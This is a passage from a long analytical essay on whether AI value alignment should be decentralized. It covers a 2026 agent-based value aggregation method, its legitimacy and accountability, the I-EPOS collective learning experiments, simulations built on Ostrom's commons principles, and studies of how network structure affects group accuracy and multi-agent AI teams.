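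The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that decentralizing doesn't make the process less legitimate in some other way.

### Should everyone have an equal say?

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) explains why people might want a say in an AI system's values. Proof that certain values were correct would justify building them into the system, but nobody can provide it and reasonable people disagree, so the designers lack a justification for imposing their own choice. Letting the people affected decide is meant to provide a political justification in place of the missing theoretical one.

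Steingrüber and Baum argue that any democratic procedure assumes some values, such as equality between voters, that some people could reasonably reject. This difficulty applies to a network of agents as much as to a ballot. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses the hopeful reply that people who disagree about values may still agree on a fair procedure.

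It is also unclear what an equal say requires. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat an AI system as a function that takes a request and every stakeholder's stated preferences and returns an output. This lets them apply tests from voting theory, such as anonymity, which requires the function to treat everyone's preferences alike. A system can pass this test by ignoring everyone, and it fails if it gives more weight to people living beside a planned wind farm, even though they may deserve it. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that people should decide such weights democratically too.

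The 2026 decentralized method doesn't give people an equal say on each score. Friend 2 gets almost half the influence over the private car's safety score because he puts most of his weight on safety. That weight reflects how important safety is to him relative to his other values, not how much the decision affects him. Two residents with the same value system would have the same influence over energy policy even if one lived next to the turbines and the other far away.

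Bachmann and colleagues also test for participation, which requires that taking part never leave someone worse off than staying away. Confidence bounds can violate this requirement. Suppose five residents score a policy at 2 out of 10 and four score it at 8, all with a bound of 5.5 and equal sensitivities. The two groups are too far apart to link, so the municipality adopts the larger group's score of 2. If a tenth resident joins with a score of 3 and the same bound, she links to both groups and everyone converges at 4.5. Her participation moves the result from 1 point away from her own score to 1.5 points away.

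With a plain average or median of everyone's scores, she wouldn't be worse off for joining. The problem comes from combining confidence bounds with a rule that adopts the largest group's view, so a central program that used both would have it too.

### How much power does a central operator have?

The second premise is largely true of AI systems today. Even in the central method of Lera-Leri and colleagues, whose settings are explicit, whoever chooses *p* and the weights can change which value comes first. Commercial systems are usually harder to inspect. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts them with laws, which democratic societies make through a process that is at least meant to be open and accountable. Few current alignment methods give the public a meaningful role, and companies keep private many of the leading reward models, which score a model's answers during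 training. *Position* (2026) adds that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" reflects whichever people the annotation budget happened to pay for.

But a central program's rules can be public, and the people affected can choose them. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians when a group has to choose a number, such as a safety threshold, because a few extreme votes have little effect on a median. Each resident could name a value for *p*, and the program could use the median.

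*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale from 0 to 5 for how much power an authority has handed over. At level 0, the authority decides alone. The right-hand column below applies the scale to a municipality that aggregates its residents' values on one server.

| Level | What the democratic process does | What it could mean in Súdwest-Fryslân |
|---|---|---|
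| 0 | Nothing | The municipality chooses *p* and the weights |
| 1 | Informs the authority | Residents give advice, which officials interpret |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision, which the authority can change only by a procedure or criteria set beforehand | Residents choose the settings, and the council can veto them on published grounds |
| 3 | Produces a binding decision | The residents' choice stands if it is lawful and feasible |
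| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions | Every new energy plan triggers a binding vote on the settings |
| 5 | Also governs when and how such processes run | Elected or randomly chosen bodies can change the voting procedure itself |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's public constitution around level 1 because the company decided what to do with it, though one of its clauses was used to train a released model. The project could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had published in advance its criteria for merging and rejecting statements, and level 3 if it had also made a binding promise to use the result.

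A high level doesn't guarantee that the people deciding represent the public. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta didn't design it to be representative. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative but only inform the company. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, and warn that an authority could bind itself to a bad decision made by poorly informed people.

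This scale doesn't measure where the computation happens. If the municipality read the eight agreements from the 2026 method and then did what it liked, the process would be at level 1 at most. A central program with settings chosen by a binding vote would be at level 3.

### Who has power in a decentralized process?

Decentralization removes an operator's power to quietly leave someone out or change the formula halfway through, because no program receives everyone's values. This protection is limited if one company supplies all the residents' agents, because a software update could change how every agent behaves.

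The designer still has other kinds of power. They set the utility functions, the confidence bounds and the schedule on which agents stop resisting, and they choose the network. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues mention that the initial links could depend on physical proximity, social similarity or indices of national culture.

The choice of who can meet whom may matter as much as the choice of *p*. The chain of agents at 1, 3, 5 and 7, each with a bound of 2.5, reaches one agreement at 4 when all four can meet each other. If the first two live in one village, the others live in another, and agents can meet only within their village, the same values and bounds lead to two agreements, at 2 and 6. A mayor who controlled who could meet could therefore make the municipality look united or split it.

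Residents would have more power if they set their own bounds and voted on the rest of the protocol. The same vote could set the rules for a central program, though, so the added legitimacy would come from the vote.

### Who answers for the result?

Schmidt treats transparency about how a decision was made as only a first step toward accountability, which also requires someone to answer questions from a body entitled to ask them, as European Commissioners do in the European Parliament. If an official runs a central program for Súdwest-Fryslân, the council can question that official, and voters can replace the council.

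It is much harder to say whom to question about an agreement between 876 agents that all followed the rules. The residents didn't choose the result, and the developer didn't know it in advance. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) describes two ways to assign responsibility for AI agents. The law could hold an agent's developer or owner strictly liable for what it does, or it could treat agents as legal persons with resources of their own. Both work better when an agent causes damage than when an agreement is merely unfair. Decentralized autonomous organizations raise the same problem, and the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar et al., 2026) lists their democratic accountability among the questions it explores.

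In the 2026 method, agents can drift outside their original bounds, so an agent joining a group doesn't prove that its resident would accept the group's agreement. This weakens an argument that a defender of decentralization might make, that nobody needs to answer for an agreement everyone consented to, just as nobody answers for a market price. The argument would be good if the consent were real. The municipality could solve the problem by taking responsibility for the protocol and its results, but that would put a central authority back in charge.

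Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI systems in general in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They think that when people with a legitimate stake still disagree, the system should pass the case to an accountable body instead of averaging their views.

Even a process without these faults could produce a bad decision. As *Position* points out, majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, so the legitimacy of a process and the quality of its results need separate checks. Changing a voting rule may also increase legitimacy without decentralizing anything. Pournaras and colleagues report that fairer voting methods in the Swiss city of Aarau and elsewhere produced more winners, represented more voters and strengthened legitimacy. This evidence comes from a short summary of a chapter by Pournaras, who favors these methods.

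### What the right to refuse protects

The best argument for the 2026 method may be that it doesn't force everyone into one agreement. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues think this makes its results fairer than maximizing total utility, because people can reject an agreement that is too far from their own views. The method also keeps minorities visible, since a group that stays separate appears in the results with its own values. Bao and colleagues warn that a model trained on average preferences can end up aligned with nobody in particular.

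A person who can refuse an agreement may still be unable to escape a decision. Steingrüber and Baum think that an AI assistant that won't buy meat for its user doesn't coerce anyone, any more than a vegan supermarket does, if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to a shop. They therefore suggest ensuring that people can choose between AI systems with different values. Ovadya and colleagues reply that switching is often hard in practice, particularly when a company has built an AI system into its devices.

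Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when they can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Energy policy plausibly meets all three conditions. A resident of Súdwest-Fryslân, for example, can't switch to another municipality's policy without moving.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people dissatisfied with an organization can leave (exit) or complain (voice), and that easy exit can weaken voice. His starting point was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most about service switched to trucks, so the railways lost the people most likely to demand improvements. The threat of leaving can also make complaints more effective, but only if losing those people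 would hurt the organization.

The example of the four friends shows how leaving a group can hurt the person who leaves. Friend 1 wants the private car. With him in the group, the private car gets a weighted total of 3.4 and car sharing gets 4.5. If he refuses the agreement and the others settle without him, the totals are 2.4 and 5.5, so the private car trails by 3.1 instead of 1.1. This does no harm if he can drive to work alone, but if all four must travel together, he has to live with an agreement that takes no account of him.

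A resident who ends up alone in a group keeps their values intact, but their influence depends on how someone turns the groups' agreements into one policy. Giving each group one vote would give that resident far too much influence, while weighting votes by group size would leave them with one vote in 876 and no allies.

Other protections don't require a minority to leave. Scharpf points to individual rights and independent courts, which limit what a majority can do. A legal minimum distance between turbines and houses, for example, would help a resident more than a right to reject an agreement. Bachmann and colleagues suggest judging fairness over a series of decisions, so that a group with a tenth of the population influences at least about a tenth of the decisions. A municipality could do this with a central program that tracked whose preferences had lost earlier.

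### Sorting people by similarity

Confidence bounds may also limit the debate that helps people form their views. Scharpf describes deliberation as a bridge between input and output legitimacy, because a good debate can improve what people ask for before they vote. Such debate requires contact between people who disagree, but the 2026 method links agents only if they are already similar.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reply that links can re-form, but two agents form a new link only after their disagreement has narrowed. Linked agents also exchange scores and weights without the reasons behind them.

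Friend 2, who thinks he drives badly, might switch to the private car if Friend 1 offered to drive. Their agents could never arrive at this solution, because they can only move their scores closer together.

This is a fair criticism of the method as a substitute for debate, but it also applies to central aggregation, since computing a median involves no deliberation either. Processes that expose people to opposing views do so through other features. In the public constitution project, which ran on one central platform, participants voted on each other's statements.

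Sorting could even help a debate if it came first. Laukkonen and colleagues want citizens' assemblies to clarify disagreements instead of forcing a single consensus. The municipality could choose a speaker from each of the eight groups for a public meeting. For that purpose, it wouldn't matter whether a network or a server had found the groups.

### Community values above a common safety floor

Laukkonen and colleagues make the most ambitious recent case for decentralizing AI values. They accept some central control to prevent harm, but they think nobody can centrally define what it means to live well, because that depends on local knowledge and personal trade-offs. They argue that trying to do so would end in paternalism or authoritarianism.

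One proposal is for AI systems to share common safety constraints and for communities to add their own values on top. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, or an online community might elect a council to set how strict its AI agents are. Groups could copy a set of values, change it and leave, so no group would need to win control of everyone's model.

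Decentralization is more convincing for tutoring than for energy policy, because two families can use tutors with different values at the same time, so exit gives real protection. Exit is less useful to people who disagree with choices made inside their own community, such as a child whose parents chose the tutor's values. Laukkonen and colleagues also recognize that communities could become isolated from each other, and they hope that common technical standards would let the communities' systems keep cooperating.

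Under the proposal, someone must still decide which questions concern safety and which concern the good life. A community might consider frank information about drugs essential to safety, while its neighbors consider it harmful. Steingrüber and Baum worry that the values everyone can agree on may be too few to regulate AI effectively, and that adding more would mean imposing them on people who object. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves say that no approach to alignment is culturally neutral. They are most willing to centralize the common floor, but that is the part of their scheme that most needs a democratic process behind it, because it would apply to everyone and no one could opt out.

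## Can agents organize their own collective decisions?

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues attribute three qualities to decentralized approaches, and the last, "self-organizing," is the easiest to defend. A system is self-organizing when order arises from its agents' local interactions without a controller imposing it. In the 2026 method, nobody decides in advance how many groups the Dutch residents will form or who will belong to each.

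People also use the word for something more ambitious, where a group can rewrite its own rules, as the members of a club can. The agents in the 2026 method settle on groups and agreements by following rules that someone else wrote. They can't vote to average differently, to hold out for longer or to widen everyone's confidence bounds.

### How a thousand households can avoid a power peak

Agents that can't change the rules can still coordinate well. *Decentralized Collective Learning for Self-managed Sharing Economies* (Pournaras, Pilgerstorfer and Asikis, 2018) introduced I-EPOS, a "collective learning" algorithm for situations where everyone's choices add up to a shared problem. For example, if too many households use electricity at once, the grid may fail.

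Each household's agent prepares several plans, such as running the appliances at the usual time or up to half an hour earlier or later. Each plan has a local cost, which here is the number of minutes it shifts the household's routine. The common goal is to spread total demand evenly over time, so the algorithm tries to reduce the variance of that demand.

The agents have to coordinate because the evenness of electricity use depends on all their plans together. If the goal were only to use less electricity, each household could pick its lowest-use plan without consulting anyone.

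The agents first arrange themselves in a tree, with one agent at the root and every other agent linked to a parent above it. They then repeat these steps:

1. Agents at the bottom of the tree pick the plan that would best even out the previous round's total demand, and send it to their parents.
2. Each parent receives one summed proposal from each branch below it. It tests every combination of accepting and rejecting these proposals, keeps the best combination, picks its own plan and sends the new sum upward.
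3. The root works out the new total and sends it back down. A household changes its plan only if every agent above it accepted the change.

Suppose households A and B each need 2 units of electricity at either 6 or 7 o'clock. Their parent, C, has only one plan, which uses 1 unit in each hour. In the first round, A and B both happen to pick 6 o'clock. In the second, both propose moving to 7.

| C's decision | Total demand at 6 o'clock | Total demand at 7 o'clock |
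|---|---|---|
| Reject both changes | 5 | 1 |
| Accept only A's or only B's | 3 | 3 |
| Accept both | 1 | 5 |

Either change alone would solve the problem, but making both would just move the peak to 7. C therefore accepts one at random. If agents ignore their own comfort, the total can never become more uneven from one round to the next, because the root can always keep the previous plans.

### Tests on electricity and bicycles

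Pournaras and colleagues tested I-EPOS on electricity use recorded in 1,000 households in the US Pacific Northwest on one day in July 2014. Each agent had 13 plans, made by shifting its household's actual use in steps of five minutes. The morning peak fell 15%, from 935 to 792 kilowatts, and the evening peak fell 11%, from 802 to 713 kilowatts.

In a bike-sharing test with 1,000 riders, each plan was a trip between stations, and the goal was to keep the stations balanced so the operator wouldn't have to move bikes between them. I-EPOS reduced the variance from about 230 to 0.58. But an agent could choose any trip its rider had made between 8 and 10 on weekday mornings, so the best trip for the stations could be one the rider rarely made. When agents gave some weight to riders' habits, they chose trips that were on average half as likely as the riders' usual ones and still cut the variance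 by a factor of more than 100.

The researchers also compared I-EPOS with three other decentralized algorithms on invented data.

| Algorithm | How agents choose | What they send |
|---|---|---|
| I-EPOS | Each picks its own plan, over several rounds | Sums of chosen plans |
| EPOS, its predecessor | Parents pick for their children, in one pass | The plans they could choose |
| COHDA | Each picks its own plan, over several rounds | Everyone's chosen plans |
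| Greedy | One after another, in one pass | A running sum |

COHDA eventually reached about the same variance as I-EPOS, but it needed more computation and much more communication, since its messages grow with the number of agents. Its advantage is that it doesn't need a tree.

Letting parents choose for their children gave only a temporary advantage. Adding this feature to I-EPOS lowered the variance after the first round from 480 to 300, but the final variance was 3.3, compared with 3.2 when each agent chose for itself.

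Pournaras and colleagues measured how close I-EPOS came to the best possible result by checking every combination of plans in small cases, such as ten agents with four plans each. Its solution always ranked in the best 3.35% of about a million combinations and was sometimes the best. They didn't run a practical central optimizer on the full problem with 1,000 households, so the tests don't show how much efficiency, if any, a grid operator would lose by decentralizing.

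### Who gives up their comfort?

Agents in I-EPOS can weigh their own comfort against the common goal. On a scale where 0 ignores comfort and 1 ignores the common goal, settings of about 0.8 to 0.9 worked well in the 2018 tests. Agents mostly got plans they liked, and the total stayed fairly even. But the algorithm used only the order in which an agent ranked its plans, so a slightly inconvenient second choice counted the same as a very disruptive one.

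Average comfort can also hide large differences between agents. Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, found that pursuing only the common goal left some agents with much more discomfort than others. They therefore had each agent minimize

*γG + βL + αU*

Here *G* is the unevenness of the total, *L* is the average discomfort, and *U* is unfairness, the standard deviation of discomfort among the agents. The weights *γ*, *β* and *α* add up to 1. The agents can calculate *U* without a list of everyone's discomfort, because it depends only on the number of agents *N*, the sum of their discomfort costs *k* and the sum of the squared costs *K*:

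*U = √(K/N − (k/N)²)*

If four households shift their routines by 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes, *k* is 60 and *K* is 1,400, so *U* is about 11 minutes. The agents can pass both sums along the tree with the messages they already send.

The 2018 study measured unfairness differently, as the standard deviation of discomfort divided by the average. It found that fairness fell sharply when agents gave a lot of weight to their own comfort. By that measure, though, four households that shift by 0, 0, 0 and 5 minutes are more than twice as unfair as four that shift by 0, 10, 20 and 30. The standard deviation alone ranks them more sensibly, at about 2 minutes for the first group and 11 for the second. But it rates a result as perfectly fair even when everyone has to shift by 30 minutes.

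Giving weight to fairness sharply reduced unfairness in the household data but made little difference in the bike data, where discomfort was already evenly spread.

People can misjudge the effect of the weights they set. The numbers for unevenness were so much larger than those for discomfort and unfairness that unevenness dominated the result at most settings. A household that gave half its weight to comfort might have noticed little effect.

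### Is collective learning participatory by nature?

In *Collective Learning*, Pournaras (2020) calls the approach "by-design participatory". People decide which plans to offer and how much weight to give their own comfort, and they don't delegate the final choice to anyone else's agent.

An I-EPOS agent always ends up with a plan from its own list, so a household that wants full control can offer just one plan. The 2026 method for combining values lacks this protection, because an agent can move outside its person's original confidence bounds.

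The same freedom makes it easy to leave the work to others. If household A offers only 6 o'clock, household B always has to move to another time. Pournaras and colleagues suggest rewards as a remedy, and Pournaras lists free riders, people who don't carry out their plans, and deliberate sabotage as open problems. Across ten applications, including library seats, parking and evacuation routes, agents that cared only about the common goal always produced a more efficient result than selfish agents did, though with more discomfort. But the researchers had programmed those agents to be altruistic, so the result doesn't show whether people would choose such settings.

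Nobody took part in the energy and bike tests, either. Software made the plans from past records, and all agents in a run had the same weights. The bike records didn't identify individuals, so the researchers treated all trips with the same postcode, birth year and gender as one person's. Even if real households set their own plans and weights, the designers would still have chosen the common goal. A household could decide how much to help flatten demand, but it couldn't propose a different aim, such as lower bills for poorer residents.

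I-EPOS also protects privacy unevenly. *Cooperative Flexibility Exchange* (2025), which applies I-EPOS to household energy, bases its privacy argument on agents exchanging only aggregated information. But an agent at the bottom of the tree has no other plans to add to its own, so its parent sees exactly which plan it picked. About half the agents in a balanced binary tree are in this position.

Those agents also have the least control over whether their changes go through. With 1,000 agents, one at the bottom can have nine above it, any of which can block a change. This matters little while every agent follows the algorithm, but a dishonest agent near the root could do a lot of damage. In *Resilient Charging Infrastructure via Decentralized Coordination of Electric Vehicles at Scale* (2025), electric vehicles build a new tree in each time window, based on which vehicles are close to each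 other. Changing the tree regularly could at least keep one agent from holding a powerful position for long.

I-EPOS also solves an easier kind of problem than choosing a single energy policy, because households can run their washing machines at different times.

### Rules for sharing a common resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that had avoided using up a shared resource, such as water, by governing it under rules they wrote themselves. Economists had often predicted that people sharing a limited resource would use it up unless someone privatized it or a central authority controlled it. In 1990, Ostrom identified eight principles behind the institutions that lasted.

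In 2012, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of these principles into rules for software agents.

| Ostrom's principle | Software version |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Only members may take resources, and a monitor watches outsiders |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | Members request resources and receive them by queue or by ration |
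| 3. Users help choose and change the rules | Members vote on whether to queue or ration |
| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | A member checks how much others take |
| 5. Graduated penalties | Longer suspensions for repeat offenses, then expulsion |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Members can appeal a penalty |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the group's right to organize | Assumed, since the simulation has no hostile authority |
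| 8. Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Not included |

The researchers wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change facts. Under these rules, an action has an official effect only if the agent has the power to produce that effect. For example, any agent might send a vote, but only a member's vote counts. When the member acting as head declares the winner, the winning method becomes the rule. An agent may still be able to take more than its share, but it has no right to, and a monitor can report it.

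Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules cover everyday matters, such as how much water each person may take. Collective-choice rules determine how people change the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may change the collective-choice rules and how. A group can change its rules at any level, but the rules at the next level up have to stay fixed while it does so.

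### What happened when principles were left out

Pitt and colleagues ran simulations with 100 members and 20 outsiders, half of whom stole from the common pool. The pool held up to 10,000 units, and the rate at which it refilled changed every 50 steps. They ran each setting 100 times, and each run ended after 500 steps, or earlier if the pool emptied or no members were left. Members could use at most about 2,002,000 units over a full run.

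| Members' behavior | Principles in force | Units used (thousands) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the rules | 1 and 2 | 780 | A fifth lasted more than twice as long as with principle 1 alone |
| All follow the rules | 1 to 3 | 1,993 | All lasted to the end |
| All follow the rules | 1 to 4, frequent checks | 405 | All ran dry before step 150 |
| Half take too much | 1 to 3 | 606 | All ended before step 160 |
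| Half take too much | 1 to 4, frequent checks | 1,306 | 30% ran dry |
| Half take too much, and some make mistakes | 1 to 3 | 765 | Four-fifths ran dry before step 140 |
| Half take too much, and some make mistakes | 1 to 4 | 1,000 | Few ran dry, but well over half the members were expelled |
| Half take too much, and some make mistakes | 1 to 5 | 1,537 | None ran dry, and many more members stayed |
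| Half take too much, and some make mistakes | 1 to 6 | 1,581 | Very few ran dry, and even more members stayed |

Graduated penalties helped because a single mistake no longer meant expulsion, and offenders had a chance to improve. Appeals kept even more members in the group, though some deliberate offenders won their appeals and continued taking too much.

Monitoring could do more harm than good. Checking one member used 50 units, about as much as a member typically requested in a step. Frequent checks covered ten members per step, using 500 units. This was worthwhile when half the members were taking too much, but it ruined groups whose members were all honest.

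Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind, but their results don't support so strong a claim. Honest groups did almost as well as possible with only the first three principles, and adding a fourth could destroy these groups.

The result most relevant to self-organization is that adding principle 3, which lets members vote, more than doubled the resources that honest groups could use, and every group survived. But members voted on the rule at every step, whereas the outside authority in the runs without voting used the same procedure only once every 50 steps. An authority that reconsidered the rule at every step might have done just as well. The result is therefore good evidence for adapting quickly, but it doesn't show that members have to make the decision themselves.

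The members also had little to decide. They chose between queuing and rationing, and the researchers had programmed them to prefer queuing when the pool was nearly full and rationing otherwise. They couldn't change the head's position, how votes were counted, or how often the monitor checked them, even though the frequency of checks could determine whether the group survived.

A group can vote on how to count its votes, but it needs a rule for counting that first vote, so at least one rule must be fixed in advance. Trevorrow and Ajmeri faced the same difficulty when they let agents choose the ethical principle *p*.

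### When members disagree about changing the code

Decentralized autonomous organizations can change more of their own rules than Pitt's agents could. In *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI*, Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) describe how anyone can write an improvement proposal, which others review before a formal vote.

In 2016, a hacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an organization that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and took a large sum. Most people in the Ethereum community wanted to return the money, but some thought the code should stand, whatever its consequences. The majority changed the blockchain's record to repay the contributors, while the minority kept the original record and continued as Ethereum Classic.

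Ballandies and colleagues compare this kind of split, called a fork, to moving to a district whose policies one prefers. The split let both sides live under rules they accepted, which is an achievement for self-organization. But it worked because two blockchains can exist side by side, unlike two energy policies for one municipality.

### What has to come from outside

Agents that write their own rules still need a reliable way to tell who is who. Some organizations limit the influence of the rich with square-root voting, which gives someone with 100 tokens 10 votes instead of 100. But if that person can split the tokens among 100 accounts, each account gets one vote, and the person has 100 votes again. Voting can't solve this problem by itself, because the fake accounts would vote too. Villagers who share an irrigation canal usually know each other, but software agents need someone to check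 their identities.

Agents also need a way to communicate. I-EPOS agents can build their own tree, but only if they already share a protocol for building one and a network that carries their messages. The tree must connect every agent and contain no loops, since a loop could make the agents count the same plan twice.

Agents find it harder to enforce their own rules. In Pitt and colleagues' simulations, the monitor never made a false report, and the program carried out every penalty. A blockchain can enforce many of its own rules in a similar way, but as the Ethereum split showed, this lasts only as long as people agree to keep running the same version of its software.

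Agents negotiating an energy policy would depend even more on outsiders, because they can't build a wind turbine or stop anyone else from building one. Under Ostrom's seventh principle, outside authorities should respect a group's right to make its own rules. The residents of Súdwest-Fryslân would also need a council that carries out their agents' decision even when the council would have preferred another.

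## Do decentralized groups decide well?

A council would be more willing to carry out its residents' decisions if their agents tended to decide well. Deciding well means being accurate when a question has a factual answer, and being faithful to what the members want when they simply want different things.

Value systems contain some judgments that evidence can correct and some that it can't. A private car's safety score can be wrong, because accident records can show roughly how safe the car is, but no record can show that Friend 2 is wrong to put 0.6 of his weight on safety.

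If the four friends' safety scores of 7, 3, 3 and 1 are guesses about the same risk, their average of 3.5 is at least as close to the truth as the individual scores are on average, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Weights express preferences, so averaging them produces a compromise rather than a better estimate. Some safety scores are also partly personal, since Friend 2 may be a worse driver than the others. Evidence that groups estimate facts well therefore applies to only part of a value system.

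### Guessing calories and counting pennies

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested how a network's shape affects the accuracy of a group's estimates. They recruited 1,360 people online to guess quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of pennies in a photo or the share of a crowd wearing hats. People first answered alone. Those in networks then had two chances to revise their answers after seeing their neighbors' average. Participants earned more money for more accurate answers.

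In 13 decentralized networks of 40 people, everyone had four neighbors. In 13 star networks of the same size, 39 people saw only the answer of the person at the center, and that person saw the average of their answers. Another 320 people, in eight control groups, revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the error of the group's average, measured in standard deviations of people's first answers.

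| Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, when the center's answer pulled the group toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, when the center's answer pulled the group away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Error fell in 12 of the 13 decentralized trials because people whose first answers were more accurate tended to change them less. Equal averaging would have left the group's average unchanged. Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 100, 140, 150 and 170, for an average of 140. If everyone moves halfway toward that average, it stays at 140. If the person who guessed 100 doesn't move and the other three still do, the average falls to 135.

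The star groups didn't do much worse overall than the decentralized groups. Results for the 57 usable questions imply that error fell by about 0.05 on average in the star groups and 0.08 in the decentralized groups. But the star groups were much less reliable, because on 27 of those questions the center pulled the group away from the correct answer. Choosing a better center beforehand would have been difficult, because people who were accurate on one kind of question were hardly more likely to be accurate on another.

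In this research, "decentralized" describes how equally people influence the result, not where the computation happens. A server that averages everyone's first answers therefore counts as fully decentralized, because it gives everyone equal influence. The experiment is good evidence against giving one person's guess too much influence, which can happen unintentionally in a network, but it isn't evidence against using a central program.

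### When a few guesses are wildly wrong

*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls centralization the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) found that centralization can make groups more or less accurate. It reanalyzed four experiments, including the one by Becker and colleagues, in which 2,885 people in 99 groups made estimates on 54 tasks. Groups with more equal influence had smaller errors when people's first guesses roughly followed a bell curve, but did worse when a few guesses were far higher than the rest, as they were in most of the tasks.

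An invented example shows why. A jar holds 100 candies. Eight people guess 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, and a ninth guesses 1,040. The plain average is 200. Suppose a new estimate gives one randomly chosen person's guess a third of the weight and the plain average the other two thirds. If that person is one of the first eight, the new estimate is between 153 and 177, which is closer to the true count than 200 is. If it is the ninth, the new estimate is 480.

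Unequal influence therefore helps in eight of the nine cases. But its one failure is so large that the average error across all nine is 100, the same as with equal influence. The theoretical model of Almaatouq and colleagues measures how often centralization helps, and they acknowledge that the choice of error measure can change how well each structure performs.

A central program can fix this more simply by taking the median. Here the median is 100, the correct answer, and nobody needs extra influence. The problem should also be smaller for value systems, because a guess on a scale from 1 to 7 can't be ten times too high.

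The reanalysis also depends on what counts as centralized. Almaatouq and colleagues treated the average of people's first answers as equal influence and assumed that any discussion afterward made influence less equal, since some people are more talkative or stubborn than others. Their result therefore partly concerns whether people should see each other's answers at all.

### A murder mystery with a false lead

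Sometimes a group has to abandon an answer that most of its members have accepted. In *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019) put 1,620 people in groups of nine and gave them fifteen minutes to solve a fictional murder. Members could search for clues, pass them to their network neighbors and see which suspect those neighbors had chosen.

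The early clues pointed to the wrong person. After five minutes, members could find enough information to identify the real murderer, though few did. After ten minutes, everyone received a clue that ruled out the main suspect. The researchers counted how many members had the right answer at the end.

| Network | Average number correct, out of 9 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| One hub linked to the eight others | 4.70 | 4.5 |
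| Central group linked to outer members in both directions | 4.37 | 4 |
| Central group that mostly receives | 4.00 | 4 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 3.53 | 1 |
| Three connected teams of three | 3.20 | 3 |
| No links | 3.19 | 3 |
| Central group that mostly sends | 3.13 | 2.5 |

Each network had 30 groups, except that the researchers assembled the groups without links from people who had received no messages in another network.

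The groups in which everyone saw everyone else's answers were the most erratic. In at least half of them, no more than one person ended with the right answer, while in others most people did. Someone who worked out the truth could tell eight people at once, but those eight could also persuade each other to stick with the wrong suspect. In the hub network, which has the same shape as Leavitt's wheel, the outer members couldn't see each other's answers. They stayed more independent, and when several of them found the right answer, the person at the hub could notice and pass it on.

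The difference in averages between the hub network and the fully connected one was not statistically significant at the 5% level. There is stronger evidence that hub groups were less likely to do very badly. The published version of the study, *Network Centralization and Collective Adaptability to a Shifting Environment* (Bernstein, Shore and Jang, 2023), emphasizes that a center helps only if information flows both ways. Groups whose center mostly sent messages did no better than people working alone.

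This is an advantage for centralized communication, but only when there is a correct answer to discover. A new clue can show that a suspect is innocent, but no similar evidence can show that a resident cares too much about the landscape. The experiment is more useful as a warning about the factual side of a consultation, where residents who hear everyone else's opinion too early may set aside something only they know.

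### AI teams with a job to do

The best arrangement for AI agents also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents work separately and the system combines their outputs. In decentralized teams, agents message each other directly. Centralized teams send all messages through a coordinating agent, and hybrid teams use both methods. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same.

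On financial analysis, centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralized teams scored 9.2% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Using a team also tended to hurt performance when a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. Models have improved since December 2025, so single agents probably now exceed that level on more tasks.

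Kim and colleagues also estimated how much teams magnify their members' errors. The factor was lower for centralized teams (4.4) than for independent ones (17.2) because a coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. Agents in the independent teams never talk to each other, so these figures don't compare centralized systems with decentralized ones.

Like Leavitt's puzzles, these tests measure task performance, not how well a group combines values. *ValueFlow* (2026) measures how changes in one agent's values spread to others. It points out that researchers typically judge multi-agent systems by accuracy or efficiency and have mostly not studied how interaction affects values.

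### A preference that no agent started with

If nobody has a preference, a faithful procedure shouldn't favor either option. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found that groups of AI agents can favor one anyway. In most of their experiments, 24 copies of a language model met in random pairs, and each picked a letter from a short list. Each agent gained 100 points if the pair's letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings but didn't know they belonged to a larger group.

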